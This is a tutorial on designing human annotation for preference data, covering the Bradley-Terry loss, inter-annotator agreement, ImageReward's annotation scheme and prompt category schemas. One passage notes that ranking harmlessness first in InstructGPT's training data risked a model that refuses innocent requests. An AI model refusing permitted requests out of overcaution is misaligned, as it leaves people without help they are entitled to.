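# Designing human annotation for preference data: prompt categories, problem flags and annotation forms

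## Preference data and the parts of an annotation scheme

Preference data record which of two or more outputs for the same prompt people judged better. The outputs come from a generator, such as a language model or a text-to-image model. The people who judge them, often paid contractors, are called annotators. Developers use the data to train a reward model, which gives each output a score meant to predict human preference, and then adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

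Preferences are most useful where a program cannot check the answer, such as whether a poem is good. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can also tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. But a reward model learns the annotators' mistakes and habits along with their good judgement, so its quality depends a good deal on how developers set up the annotators' work.

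### One prompt and two answers

In the university lecture *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, Zhao (2026) gives students a prompt asking for a two- or three-sentence explanation of opportunity cost for a high school student. Answer A defines the term formally, gives the example of a Saturday spent studying instead of at a concert, and adds a sentence about resource allocation. Answer B, about half as long, describes opportunity cost as what you give up when you choose and illustrates it with the price of a lunch.

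Suppose an annotator prefers answer B to answer A because a teenager would follow B more easily. The resulting preference pair contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the annotator's reason. Rankings of more than two answers break down into pairs of the same kind, so a ranking of four answers gives six pairs.

Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers B to A is then

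$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,B)} + e^{r(x,A)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training needs a number that is small when the model gives the chosen output a high probability and large when it does not. That number is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

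Here is the pair above with three invented sets of scores:

| Score of B (chosen) | Score of A (rejected) | Gap | Probability that B wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

At each training step, an algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the average loss, which tends to raise the scores of chosen outputs and lower those of rejected ones. The size of a single pair's effect on the gap equals one minus the probability in the table, which is 0.27 for the top row and 0.73 for the bottom row. Pairs where the model scores the rejected output higher therefore have the largest effect. This is desirable when the model is wrong, but a pair the annotator mislabelled has just as large an effect.

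The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73 as the top row. A pair therefore shows which answer was better, but not whether either was good.

When annotators disagree, the gap the model learns depends on whether the developer keeps every vote. If three of four annotators prefer B and all four votes go into the training data, the loss on those votes is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. If the developer first reduces the votes to a single win for B, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows.

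The model also assumes that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers B to A and A to C also prefers B to C), that a single number determines them, that only differences between scores matter, and that the pairs are independent, with no effect of who judged them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and says that they are often violated in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, justifies using the model by its simple loss and does not claim that it captures every source of variation in preference. The data therefore needs separate fields for anything an annotator knows beyond which response won.

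### Labels on the prompt, the output and the comparison

An annotator can attach labels to the prompt, to a single output, or to the comparison of outputs. Each kind of label can record information that the other two don't.

Zhao uses the prompt "Tell me about Python" to illustrate ambiguity. An annotator who thinks of the programming language and one who thinks of the snake may well prefer different responses, and if only the comparisons are recorded, their disagreement looks like carelessness. A prompt flag marks a problem with the prompt, such as unclear intent or personal data, so a developer can trace the disagreement to the prompt. Annotators can also sort prompts using a category schema, a fixed list of types with rules for choosing among them. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors label prompts by use case, and 45.6% were requests to generate text, while only 2.6% were questions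 to answer from a supplied text. Developers can use such counts to see which kinds of request are common in the reward model's training data and which are rare.

Labels on a single output record its quality without comparing it to another output. The annotator may rate it, say from 1 to 5, or tick an error checkbox, which marks a specific fault such as incorrect information. These labels matter most when both outputs are bad. If two answers both contain invented facts and the annotator has to pick one, the resulting pair looks exactly like a pair of good answers with a close winner. Zhao lists this forced choice as one of the ways preference data go wrong, because the reward model then trains on noise.

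For the two answers about opportunity cost, a comparison reveals more than separate ratings. Both answers are correct and keep to the requested length, so an annotator might well give each 4 out of 5 and tick no error box. Only a direct comparison shows that one suits a high school student better. Comparing also requires the annotator to weigh different qualities against each other, such as a clearer example against a fuller definition. Developers can derive preference pairs from ratings by treating the higher-rated output as the chosen one, but equal ratings produce no pair to train on.

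Annotators can also rate how much better the winning response is. Lambert observes that in practice almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training with the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can still use the ratings to inspect narrow wins separately or leave them out.

### The decisions in a scheme

The annotation scheme is the whole design behind the data. The annotation form, which the literature also calls the annotation instrument, is one part of it: the questions, scales, checkboxes and screens that an annotator works through. The scheme behind ImageReward, a 2023 reward model for generated images, takes annotators from the prompt to a ranking of images. Whoever designs a scheme has to settle at least the following:

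- Which labels to collect, at which level and on what scale. A five-point comparison with "about the same" in the middle allows a tie, and an eight-point one has no middle, so the annotator must lean one way.
- What the guidelines tell annotators to value, and what should win when values conflict, as when the friendlier answer contains an error.
- The order of the tasks. An annotator who has already seen the outputs may read an unclear prompt in the light of them.
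- Who annotates. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors after a screening test, and they state that their procedure aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers, and not with "human values" at large.
- How many people judge each item. One is cheapest, but then nobody can measure agreement on that item.
- What annotators may skip. Without a way out they have to guess on hopeless items, and with too easy a way out they may drop the hard ones.
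- How to combine several answers to the same item: by majority, by averaging, or by keeping them all.

Changing other parts of an annotation scheme may change the data even when the form stays the same. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one scale for all its comparisons of answers from language models, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. One vendor supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and their preferences clustered around −2 and 2. Another vendor supplied the annotators for multilingual prompts, and their preferences clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers, so the comparison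 does not isolate the vendor's influence.

The rule for combining judgements can matter as much as the scale. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per item. They dropped the item if any annotator chose "neither response is valid", an option that labels the responses rather than comparing them. Otherwise they kept the three judgements closest to each other, discarded the item if those differed by more than 2, and rounded the average to the nearest whole number. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The rule keeps 1, 1 and 2, whose average of 1.33 rounds to 1, meaning that the second response is slightly better. A majority vote would record only that the second response won. Keeping every vote would also show that one annotator in five preferred the first response, and fairly clearly. None of these methods is neutral, so users of a dataset need to know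 which one its makers chose.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often, or how closely, annotators give the same answer to the same item. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of outputs and choose each time among "A better", "equal" and "B better". The counts are invented:

| | Annotator 2: A better | Annotator 2: equal | Annotator 2: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: A better | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
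| Annotator 1: equal | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Annotator 1: B better | 4 | 2 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on the diagonal, (30 + 10 + 34)/100 = 0.74. Some of this agreement would occur even if both annotators answered at random. The amount depends on the number of options and how often annotators use each one. Two annotators who pick at random, with each option equally likely, agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio therefore advise against comparing raw agreement across studies.

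Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Each annotator chose "A better" 40% of the time, "equal" 20% and "B better" 40%, so the expected agreement is $A_e = 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

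In plain kappa every disagreement counts the same, whether the annotators gave neighbouring answers or opposite ones. On an ordered scale that is a poor fit, and the remedy is to weight each disagreement by its size. Number the $k$ options from 1 to $k$. Let $O_{ij}$ be the observed share of items that the first annotator put in option $i$ and the second in option $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the share expected by chance. The quadratic-weighted form, as *SHOE* (2026), a paper on evaluating image understanding, sets it out, is

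$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}, \qquad D_e = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With three options, a one-step disagreement has weight 1/4 and a two-step disagreement has weight 1. The table has 20 one-step and 6 two-step disagreements, so $D_o$ is (20 × 0.25 + 6 × 1)/100 = 0.11. Chance alone would produce about 32 of each, so $D_e$ is (32 × 0.25 + 32 × 1)/100 = 0.40. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.11/0.40 ≈ 0.73.

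In a second case, the totals and the raw agreement of 0.74 are the same, but the annotators agree on all 20 "equal" pairs and choose opposite winners in all 26 disagreements. Plain kappa stays at 0.59, but weighted kappa falls to 1 − 0.26/0.40 = 0.35. The second case is much worse for preference data because a quarter of the pairs now have contradictory winners.

Correcting for chance matters most for labels that rarely apply, as is the case for many flags and error checkboxes. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, imagines two psychiatrists who assess 1,000 patients. They agree that 990 are normal, and each diagnoses a different 5 as paranoid. Raw agreement is 99%, but the chance-corrected value is slightly below zero. The same problem arises when two annotators tick a rare error box on different outputs.

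Published agreement values also need careful interpretation. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 for the initial ratings and 0.706 after quality checks that included at least two human reviews of each annotation. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for their comparisons and attribute it partly to removing outlying judgements and contested items. That figure describes the cleaned data and is limited evidence of how often two annotators would agree on a new pair. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had new annotators judge pairs from an existing dataset and reports only 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient for any number of annotators. These numbers can't be compared directly because the scales and coefficients differ.

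### Agreement and correctness

Even a genuine kappa of 1 would not establish that the labels are right. Artstein compares two thermometers, one accurate to a tenth of a degree and the other to four tenths. The first gives more consistent readings, but they can be consistently wrong if it is not properly calibrated. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers of the same event may likewise share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since annotators may make errors, find the prompt unclear, or want different things.

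In preference data, the bias that annotators share may simply be a preference for longer answers. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair, and both would choose answer A about opportunity cost even if a high school student learned more from B. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour length, and no coefficient computed from their labels alone would show the bias. Zhao suggests mixing in pairs whose right answer is already known, and testing whether length by itself predicts the winner. The length test is easy to run but inconclusive, because the longer answers may sometimes have been better.

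## ImageReward: one scheme from prompt to ranking

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, published the full annotation document with *ImageReward*: the questions, the guidelines and the answers to annotators' queries. The design is early, and its makers later changed much of it, but the documentation is complete enough to follow an annotator through every step.

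THUDM, the organisation account that hosts the dataset on Hugging Face, gives a sample record whose prompt begins "a magical forest that separates the good world from the dark world". An annotator put the prompt under Outdoor Scenes and judged eight images for it. One image has rank 3 and a rating of 6 out of 7 on each of three scales. All other images of the forest described below are invented.

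### Choosing the prompts and the annotators

The prompts come from DiffusionDB, an open dataset of 1.8 million prompts that real users wrote for an image generator. Xu and colleagues wanted 10,000 that would cover the range of what people ask for. A random sample would probably have contained many variations on the most popular requests, so they used a graph method:

1. A language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each prompt into a vector. Prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
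2. The algorithm links each prompt to its 150 nearest neighbours, using the cosine similarity of the vectors.
3. Each prompt gets a score that depends on how many of its neighbours the algorithm has not yet selected.
4. The algorithm selects a prompt by its score, recalculates the scores and repeats until it has enough prompts.

Once the selection includes a few enchanted forests, the scores of similar prompts fall and the algorithm picks other subjects. The computation grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the researchers split the 1.8 million into 100 groups of about 20,000 and took 100 prompts from each, which cut the computation roughly a hundredfold. But the algorithm cannot detect similarities across groups, so it could select two nearly identical forest prompts. A selection method also cannot add kinds of prompts that the source lacks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge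 that real use of image generators goes far beyond the strange prompts people try out in DiffusionDB.

Each selected prompt came with four to nine images, also from DiffusionDB. Together they form 177,304 possible pairs, or about 18 per prompt.

A professional annotation company supplied the annotators. Candidates studied the guidelines and examples, then took a test. The researchers compared each candidate's answers with the researchers' own and with the annotators' combined answers, and rejected candidates with low agreement. Ouyang and colleagues had screened InstructGPT's contractors in a similar way, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings and on recognising sensitive text. They also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could identify, so that the team would cover many groups. Screening for agreement with researchers excludes careful people whose taste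 differs from the researchers', as well as careless people.

ImageReward's annotators worked with Chinese machine translations of the prompts and could use a search engine for unfamiliar words such as an artist's name. Translation adds a source of error that annotators cannot record on the form. If a translation dropped the dark world from the forest prompt, the annotator would judge how well the images match a different request.

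### Labelling the prompt and rating the images

The annotator first categorizes the prompt by choosing, from a drop-down menu of twelve categories, the one that best fits the main object of the description. The forest prompt's category was Outdoor Scenes. The annotator then comes to a yes/no box for unclear intent, which they should tick only if they could not say what a reasonable image would look like. Xu and colleagues give "a brand new medium" as an example of an unclear prompt. "The good world" is also vague, but the box should stay empty because a forest between a bright landscape and a gloomy one would be a reasonable answer.

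The last question about the prompt has boxes for sexual content, violent content, content that defames a group, and information that could identify a person. It also has a "no such problems" box, which distinguishes annotators who looked and found nothing from those who overlooked the question.

The annotator then goes through the images one at a time and rates each from 1 to 7 on three scales:

- **Alignment** measures how well the image matches the text. At 7, the image contains every object in the text with the right properties.
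- **Fidelity** measures whether things have the shape and features they should have. At 4, there is an obvious mistake that does not spoil the picture, such as a tyre separated from its car.
- **Overall quality** takes everything together. At 1, the image is useless or could do real damage, and at 7 the annotator cannot think of an improvement.

An image can have high fidelity even if its scene could not exist. The guidelines give the example of a unicorn, which should have only one horn. So a magical forest may glow, but a tree whose trunk does not meet its roots should lose points. There is no formula for the overall rating, so the annotator has to decide how much a floating tree matters compared with a missing dark world.

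Each image also has seven error checkboxes, plus one for no problems. Three concern the drawing: repeated generation (such as a second body attached to a horse), malformed bodies, and blur so strong that objects are unrecognisable. The other four cover psychological discomfort, sexual content, violence and defamation of a group. Harmlessness is one of the scheme's three main criteria but has no scale of its own, so a slightly eerie forest and a gruesome one could get the same tick for discomfort.

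The data given to users leaves out some of these answers. The sample record has fields for the category, the rank and the three ratings, but none for the prompt flags or the error checkboxes. A user who sees a low rating for fidelity therefore cannot tell whether the cause was a malformed body or a blurred picture.

### Ranking with five slots

Finally, the annotator sees all the images for the prompt and drags them into five slots, from best to worst. Two images in the same slot count as tied, and no slot may hold more than two.

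With $n$ images and $t$ slots that hold two, the ranking gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} - t$$

ordered pairs, since each shared slot turns one pair into a tie. Nine images form 36 pairs. Five slots have room for ten images, so the only way to place nine is to put two in each of four slots and one in the fifth. That always makes four ties and leaves 32 ordered pairs. The limits for other numbers of images follow in the same way:

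| Images | All pairs | Fewest ties | Most ties | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 to 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 12 to 14 |
| 7 | 21 | 2 | 3 | 18 to 19 |
| 8 | 28 | 3 | 4 | 24 to 25 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

Here is one way the eight forest images could have ended up, assuming that rank 3 means the third slot. The overall ratings are in brackets, and only image D is real:

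| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (7), B (7) | C (6) | D (6), E (6) | F (4), G (4) | H (2) |

Three slots hold two images each, and these ties leave 25 ordered pairs. D ranks below A, B and C, level with E, and above F, G and H. C ranks above D although both have an overall rating of 6.

But the slots can also force annotators to make distinctions they don't see. If C, D and E are equally good, they still cannot share a slot, so one of them has to be ranked above or below the other two for no reason. Eight equally good images would yield at least 24 ordered pairs, all of them meaningless. Xu and colleagues tell annotators not to hesitate to mark similar images as tied, but set the limit to make them distinguish between different qualities. These aims conflict when many images are alike. With nine clearly different images, the annotator has to declare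 four false ties. False ties are less harmful for training because they only remove pairs, while arbitrary rankings add noise.

### How many prompts and pairs remained

After two months of annotation, Xu and colleagues had 8,878 valid prompts and 136,892 pairs. They do not report how many of the missing 1,122 prompts were lost because annotators flagged them. Annotators could also skip a prompt, up to a limit, if it made them uncomfortable, confused them or required knowledge they lacked, and other prompts may have dropped out at inspection. Some troublesome prompts stayed in. The researchers trace violent and disturbing images in the annotated data to prompts that asked for horror, and they note that the Abstract category contains more low-quality prompts than the others.

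The number of pairs fell by 23%, about twice the percentage drop in prompts. If the lost prompts had the usual number of images, the remaining ones started with about 157,400 possible pairs, some 20,500 more than the dataset contains. Ties could account for this further 13% loss. Because the slots force some ties, nine images always lose 11% of their pairs, and eight lose between 11% and 14%.

### When alignment and fidelity conflict

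An image that follows the prompt closely may be badly drawn, so annotators need to know which matters more. For most tasks, Xu and colleagues place fidelity and harmlessness above alignment. They rank the better-aligned image higher only if it clearly matches the text better, is only slightly worse in fidelity and harmlessness, and has no content in a "sensitive area". Their example of a sensitive area is the human body, which must not be drawn wrong.

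Take two more images for the forest prompt. Image Q is a flawless forest with no sign of two worlds. Image P shows both worlds, with a fault that varies:

| Fault in image P | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One tree floats just above the ground | P | The match is clearly better and the fault is slight |
| Most of the trees have fallen into fragments | Q | The fault is more than slight |
| A traveller on the path has a malformed hand | Q | The fault concerns a human body |
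| The dark world contains a mutilated corpse | Q | The image is much more harmful |

The floating tree and the malformed hand may take up equally little of the picture, yet they lead to opposite results. There is a practical case for this difference, since malformed bodies were the most common fault the annotators marked, and a reward model trained on these pairs should penalise them heavily.

The harder cases lie between the first two rows. The document illustrates the trade-offs with three sets of pictures but does not define "clearly" or "slightly". Two annotators can follow the guidelines, disagree about how many floating trees count as a slight fault, and choose opposite winners. The order of priorities is also open to dispute. Someone who wants a rough idea for a stage set may prefer P despite its broken trees, because Q leaves out the main thing requested, while someone who needs a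 finished poster will probably prefer Q.

If two images match the text equally well but are harmful in different ways, annotators should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm a user, or tie the two if they cannot tell. Repeated generation counts as a milder fault than other failures of fidelity, but a more realistic image with about the same alignment should rank at least one level higher. In cases these rules don't cover, annotators should ask themselves which image they would rather receive from an "AI painter".

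### What came from InstructGPT

Much of this document closely follows the labelling instructions that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for InstructGPT. Their criteria for text were helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They too told labellers to prefer a more helpful answer to a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a "high stakes domain" such as medical or legal advice. They ended by asking which answer the labeller would rather receive from a customer assistant. ImageReward's version of the exception contains the word "truthfulness", although truthfulness is not one of ImageReward's criteria.

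Many of the questions recur as well:

| What the annotator judges | InstructGPT | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Type of prompt | Ten use cases | Twelve categories |
| Unclear intent | Yes/no | Yes/no |
| Overall quality of the output | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Match with the request | Yes/no: fails to follow the instruction; satisfies a stated constraint | Alignment, 1 to 7 |
| Accuracy or form | Yes/no: hallucination (invented information) | Fidelity, 1 to 7, and boxes for repetition, bodies and blur |
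| Sexual content, violence, attacks on protected groups | Yes/no for each | Yes/no for each |
| Other harm | Yes/no: harmful advice; encourages violence or self-harm; inappropriate for a customer assistant | Box for psychological discomfort |
| Opinion and moral judgement | Yes/no for each | Not asked |
| Order of the outputs | Ranking, ties encouraged | Ranking, at most two per slot |

The questions about harm needed little change for images, but those about accuracy had to be replaced. Ouyang and colleagues had also tried a general question about whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because labellers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. ImageReward's box for discomfort avoids that problem because annotators report how they feel, but the answer then depends on the annotator.

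ImageReward applies to its training data the order of priorities from the published InstructGPT instructions, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first. InstructGPT used those instructions for the final evaluation of its models. When labellers produced its training data, helpfulness came first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, which risked making it refuse innocent ones too. Anyone who borrows a set of guidelines should therefore check which stage of the original project it was written for.

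### One annotator and an inspector

For each prompt, a single annotator answered all the questions. Quality inspectors then checked every annotation, and invalid ones went to another annotator for relabelling. Ouyang and colleagues also had a single contractor label most comparisons, citing cost. With three annotators per prompt, the same budget would have covered roughly a third as many prompts.

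Inspection can catch an annotator who ranks at random or overlooks an extra leg. It is a poor substitute for a second annotator's ranking, because the inspector only judges whether a finished ranking is acceptable. If one person prefers the misty forest and another the colourful one, both rankings would pass, and the dataset would include only whichever came first, with no record of the disagreement. To measure agreement, Xu and colleagues needed a separate set of 40 prompts, on which two annotators preferred the same image 65.3% of the time.

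Single annotation also makes the dataset look larger than it is. All 32 pairs from a set of nine images reflect one person's taste on one occasion, but the usual training loss treats pairs as independent. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem. When they shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. For ImageReward, 8,878 rankings is a more realistic measure of the evidence than 136,892 pairs.

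Doubling the training set from 4,000 to 8,000 prompts raised the model's accuracy only from 64.71% to 65.14%. A second judgement on 4,000 prompts might have been more useful than another 4,000 prompts, particularly for finding out which preferences people share. *ImageReward* did not test this, but it names single annotation as a limitation and suggests several annotators per prompt for future work. *HPSv3* (Ma, 2025), a later project on preferences between generated images, reports 9 to 19 experts per image and an agreement threshold of 0.9. A cheaper compromise would be to give a random tenth of the prompts to a second annotator who cannot see the first answer.

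### Rankings that must match the ratings

The form rejects a ranking that contradicts the annotator's earlier ratings. If the annotator gave image H an overall rating of 2 and image A a 7, they cannot submit a ranking with H above A. This catches slips, such as dragging an image to the wrong end, when they are easiest to correct.

Xu and colleagues do not specify which ratings the check uses. Image P might have 7 for alignment and 5 for fidelity, and image Q the reverse. No strict order would then match both scales, so the overall rating is the only plausible basis for the check. The check must also allow images with equal ratings to go into different slots, because otherwise annotators could not place three images rated 6.

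The drawback is that the ranking no longer gives independent evidence. Annotators rate the images one by one, and their standards may shift as they go. Someone who gives the first forest a 6 may realise after seeing all eight that it is only average. The side-by-side view is the better basis for judgement, but the form still requires the ranking to match the earlier rating. A conscientious annotator will go back and correct the rating, but a hurried one may change the ranking until the form accepts it, which puts the less considered judgement into the training pairs.

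The check also removes a useful warning sign, since frequent contradictions between ratings and rankings can point to a careless annotator, a confusing scale or images that are hard to tell apart. Ratings and rankings agree in ImageReward's data because the form requires it, so their agreement is not evidence of reliability. A form could instead warn the annotator about a contradiction, let them revise either answer or confirm both, and save the original answers.

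### What the makers changed in VisionReward

A year later, several of the same researchers worked on *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which had annotators label 48,000 images, including 16,000 from ImageReward's dataset. Instead of giving three broad ratings and a ranking, annotators chose graded descriptions for specific features, which the researchers converted into 61 yes/no questions. Annotators now rated harmlessness on a scale from safe to very harmful, and they graded bodies, faces and hands separately instead of ticking a single box for malformed bodies.

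The new scheme also handles trade-offs differently. ImageReward's annotators had only the guidelines to help them weigh a floating tree against a missing dark world. In *VisionReward*, annotators judge each feature separately, and a statistical model learns from preference pairs how much weight to give each answer. These weights can be inspected, unlike the reasoning behind a ranking. However, 20,000 of the 44,000 image pairs the model learned from came from ImageReward's dataset, so the old guidelines still influence the weights.

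Software took over some tasks that people had done. ChatGPT rewrote the prompts for the project's videos in standard English and discarded those that were fragmentary or hard to understand. In ImageReward, annotators had made that decision using an unclear-intent box. For images, an existing automatic score replaced human judgement of alignment.

The project kept the training and inspection of annotators, and its guidelines gave more than ten examples for each judgement. Xu and colleagues credit these measures for a consistency of 89.29% on the yes/no answers for images. This figure is not directly comparable with ImageReward's 65.3%, which measures something different. Most images got a middling grade on most features, so a question such as whether an image is "very clear" usually has the same answer, and annotators would often agree on it by chance. For the test set of preferences, the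 researchers went back to direct comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral middle, this time averaging the scores of several annotators.

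## Sorting prompts into categories

A prompt category is a label for the type of request, chosen from a category schema. ImageReward's annotators chose one of twelve categories based on the main object in the description. Other schemas sort prompts by task, language or the skill an annotator needs, so the same prompt can get very different labels under different schemas.

### What a category can record

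Suppose someone writes to a chatbot in German. They paste in a Python function that calculates the interest on a savings account, complain that the total is wrong, and ask for a corrected version with a short explanation for a beginner. Here is how six kinds of category would describe this invented prompt:

| What the category records | Label | What a developer can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Personal finance | Checking which topics the data cover |
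| Task | Rewriting supplied text | Checking which kinds of request the data cover |
| Skill required | Programming | Finding annotators who can judge the answers |
| Difficulty | Easy, for a programmer | Balancing simple and demanding prompts |
| Language | German, with Python code | Finding annotators who can read the answers |
| Single correct answer | Yes for the interest, no for the explanation | Deciding what a program could check instead |

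Difficulty is the least clear of these because it can describe either the prompt or the comparison. HelpSteer3-Preference selects some of its prompts partly by complexity, which is a property of the prompt. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, instead rates the difficulty of the comparison. Wang and colleagues explain that a comparison there is easy if the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, and hard if the worse answer has those advantages. The German prompt could be simple and still produce a hard comparison if the wrong correction came with a long, neatly formatted explanation.

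A schema is easier to apply when all its labels are of one kind. If a single list contained Finance, Programming and German, one prompt could fit all three, and annotators would need another rule for choosing among them.

### Sorting by subject and sorting by task

PartiPrompts is a set of 1,600 English prompts for testing image generators, introduced in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) along with the generator Parti. Each prompt is labeled with one of twelve broad categories and with a challenge, the aspect that makes it difficult, chosen from a separate list.

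The second label can reveal a pattern that sorting by subject would hide. For example, a generator might fail on both "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a fork to the left of a plate". Sorting by subject would put one failure under animals and the other under tableware, but a challenge label for spatial position would group them.

InstructGPT's ten use cases sort prompts by task. Ouyang and colleagues report the share of each among the customer prompts in their reward model's dataset. The examples below are invented and all concern bulldogs:

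| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bulldog who joins a circus. |
| Open QA (question answering) | 12.4% | Why do bulldogs snore? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ten names for a bulldog. |
| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with an assistant about a new puppy |
| Rewrite | 6.6% | Make this advert for bulldog puppies more formal. |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Sum up this article on bulldog breeding. |
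| Classification | 3.5% | Is this review of a bulldog calendar positive? |
| Other | 3.5% | A request that fits none of the other use cases |
| Closed QA | 2.6% | According to the text below, what do bulldogs eat? |
| Extract | 1.9% | List every breeder named in this article. |

All of these would probably fall under Animals in a subject schema. Conversely, nearly every prompt for an image generator asks for a new picture, so almost all image prompts would fall under Generation in InstructGPT's schema. A developer therefore learns much more from sorting text prompts by task than from sorting image prompts that way.

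The category proportions in the two datasets also mean different things. Yu and colleagues wrote most of the PartiPrompts prompts themselves and took about 7% from earlier papers, so the size of each category reflects what they wanted to test. InstructGPT's proportions are closer to a measure of demand, but only among customers who tried the models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting. Ouyang and colleagues excluded prompts from customers' finished products and allowed at most 200 prompts per user.

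Ouyang and colleagues use the category shares to explain why InstructGPT beat versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Such collections favour tasks that a program can score, like classification and question answering. Those two categories made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues add that the public collections may also lack variety. The category counts alone cannot separate the two explanations.

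The boundaries between task categories are also unclear. One of the paper's example prompts for Rewrite contains a summary of a Broadway play and a request for an outline of a commercial for it. This could be Rewrite, because the outline is based on an existing text, or Generation, because the outline is a new piece of writing. Annotators need a rule for such cases, for example that a prompt with a supplied text never counts as Generation.

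### One portrait, three possible categories

The prompt "Portrait of a man who looks like a bulldog, oil on canvas" causes the same trouble in a subject schema that includes People, Animals and Arts. The man is the sitter, the bulldog is what he resembles, and oil on canvas is the medium. An annotator could defend any of the three labels, and several designs are possible:

| Design | Result for the portrait | Main drawback |
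|---|---|---|
| One label, no rule | People, Animals or Arts | The label depends on the annotator |
| One label, chosen by main object | Probably People | Searches for animals or paintings miss the prompt |
| All labels that apply | People, Animals, Arts | Annotators differ in how many they tick |
| One subject and one challenge | People; resemblance to an animal | The medium goes unrecorded |
| Separate fields for subject, medium and challenge | Man; oil painting; resemblance to an animal | More questions per prompt |

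An annotator following the main-object rule might still regard the painting itself as the main object and choose Arts. The guidelines could prevent this with an instruction to ignore the medium and anything mentioned only as a comparison.

Single labels make counting easy because the shares add up to 100%, as InstructGPT's do apart from rounding. Each prompt in PartiPrompts has one category and one challenge, although the paper acknowledges that several of each could apply. With several labels per prompt, the portrait would turn up in every relevant search, but a developer looking under Animals for badly drawn dogs would also find it, even though the picture should not contain a dog.

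Separate fields work best for the portrait because each question has a fairly clear answer. However, if the two extra questions take ten seconds per prompt, they add about 28 hours of work for 10,000 prompts. That time is probably well spent if the developer plans to study the medium or the challenge, and wasted otherwise.

### How many categories, and what "other" is for

Splitting categories quickly makes them small. PartiPrompts averages 133 prompts in each of its twelve categories. Dividing each category by just ten types of challenge would give 120 combinations with about 13 prompts each, too few to compare two generators reliably.

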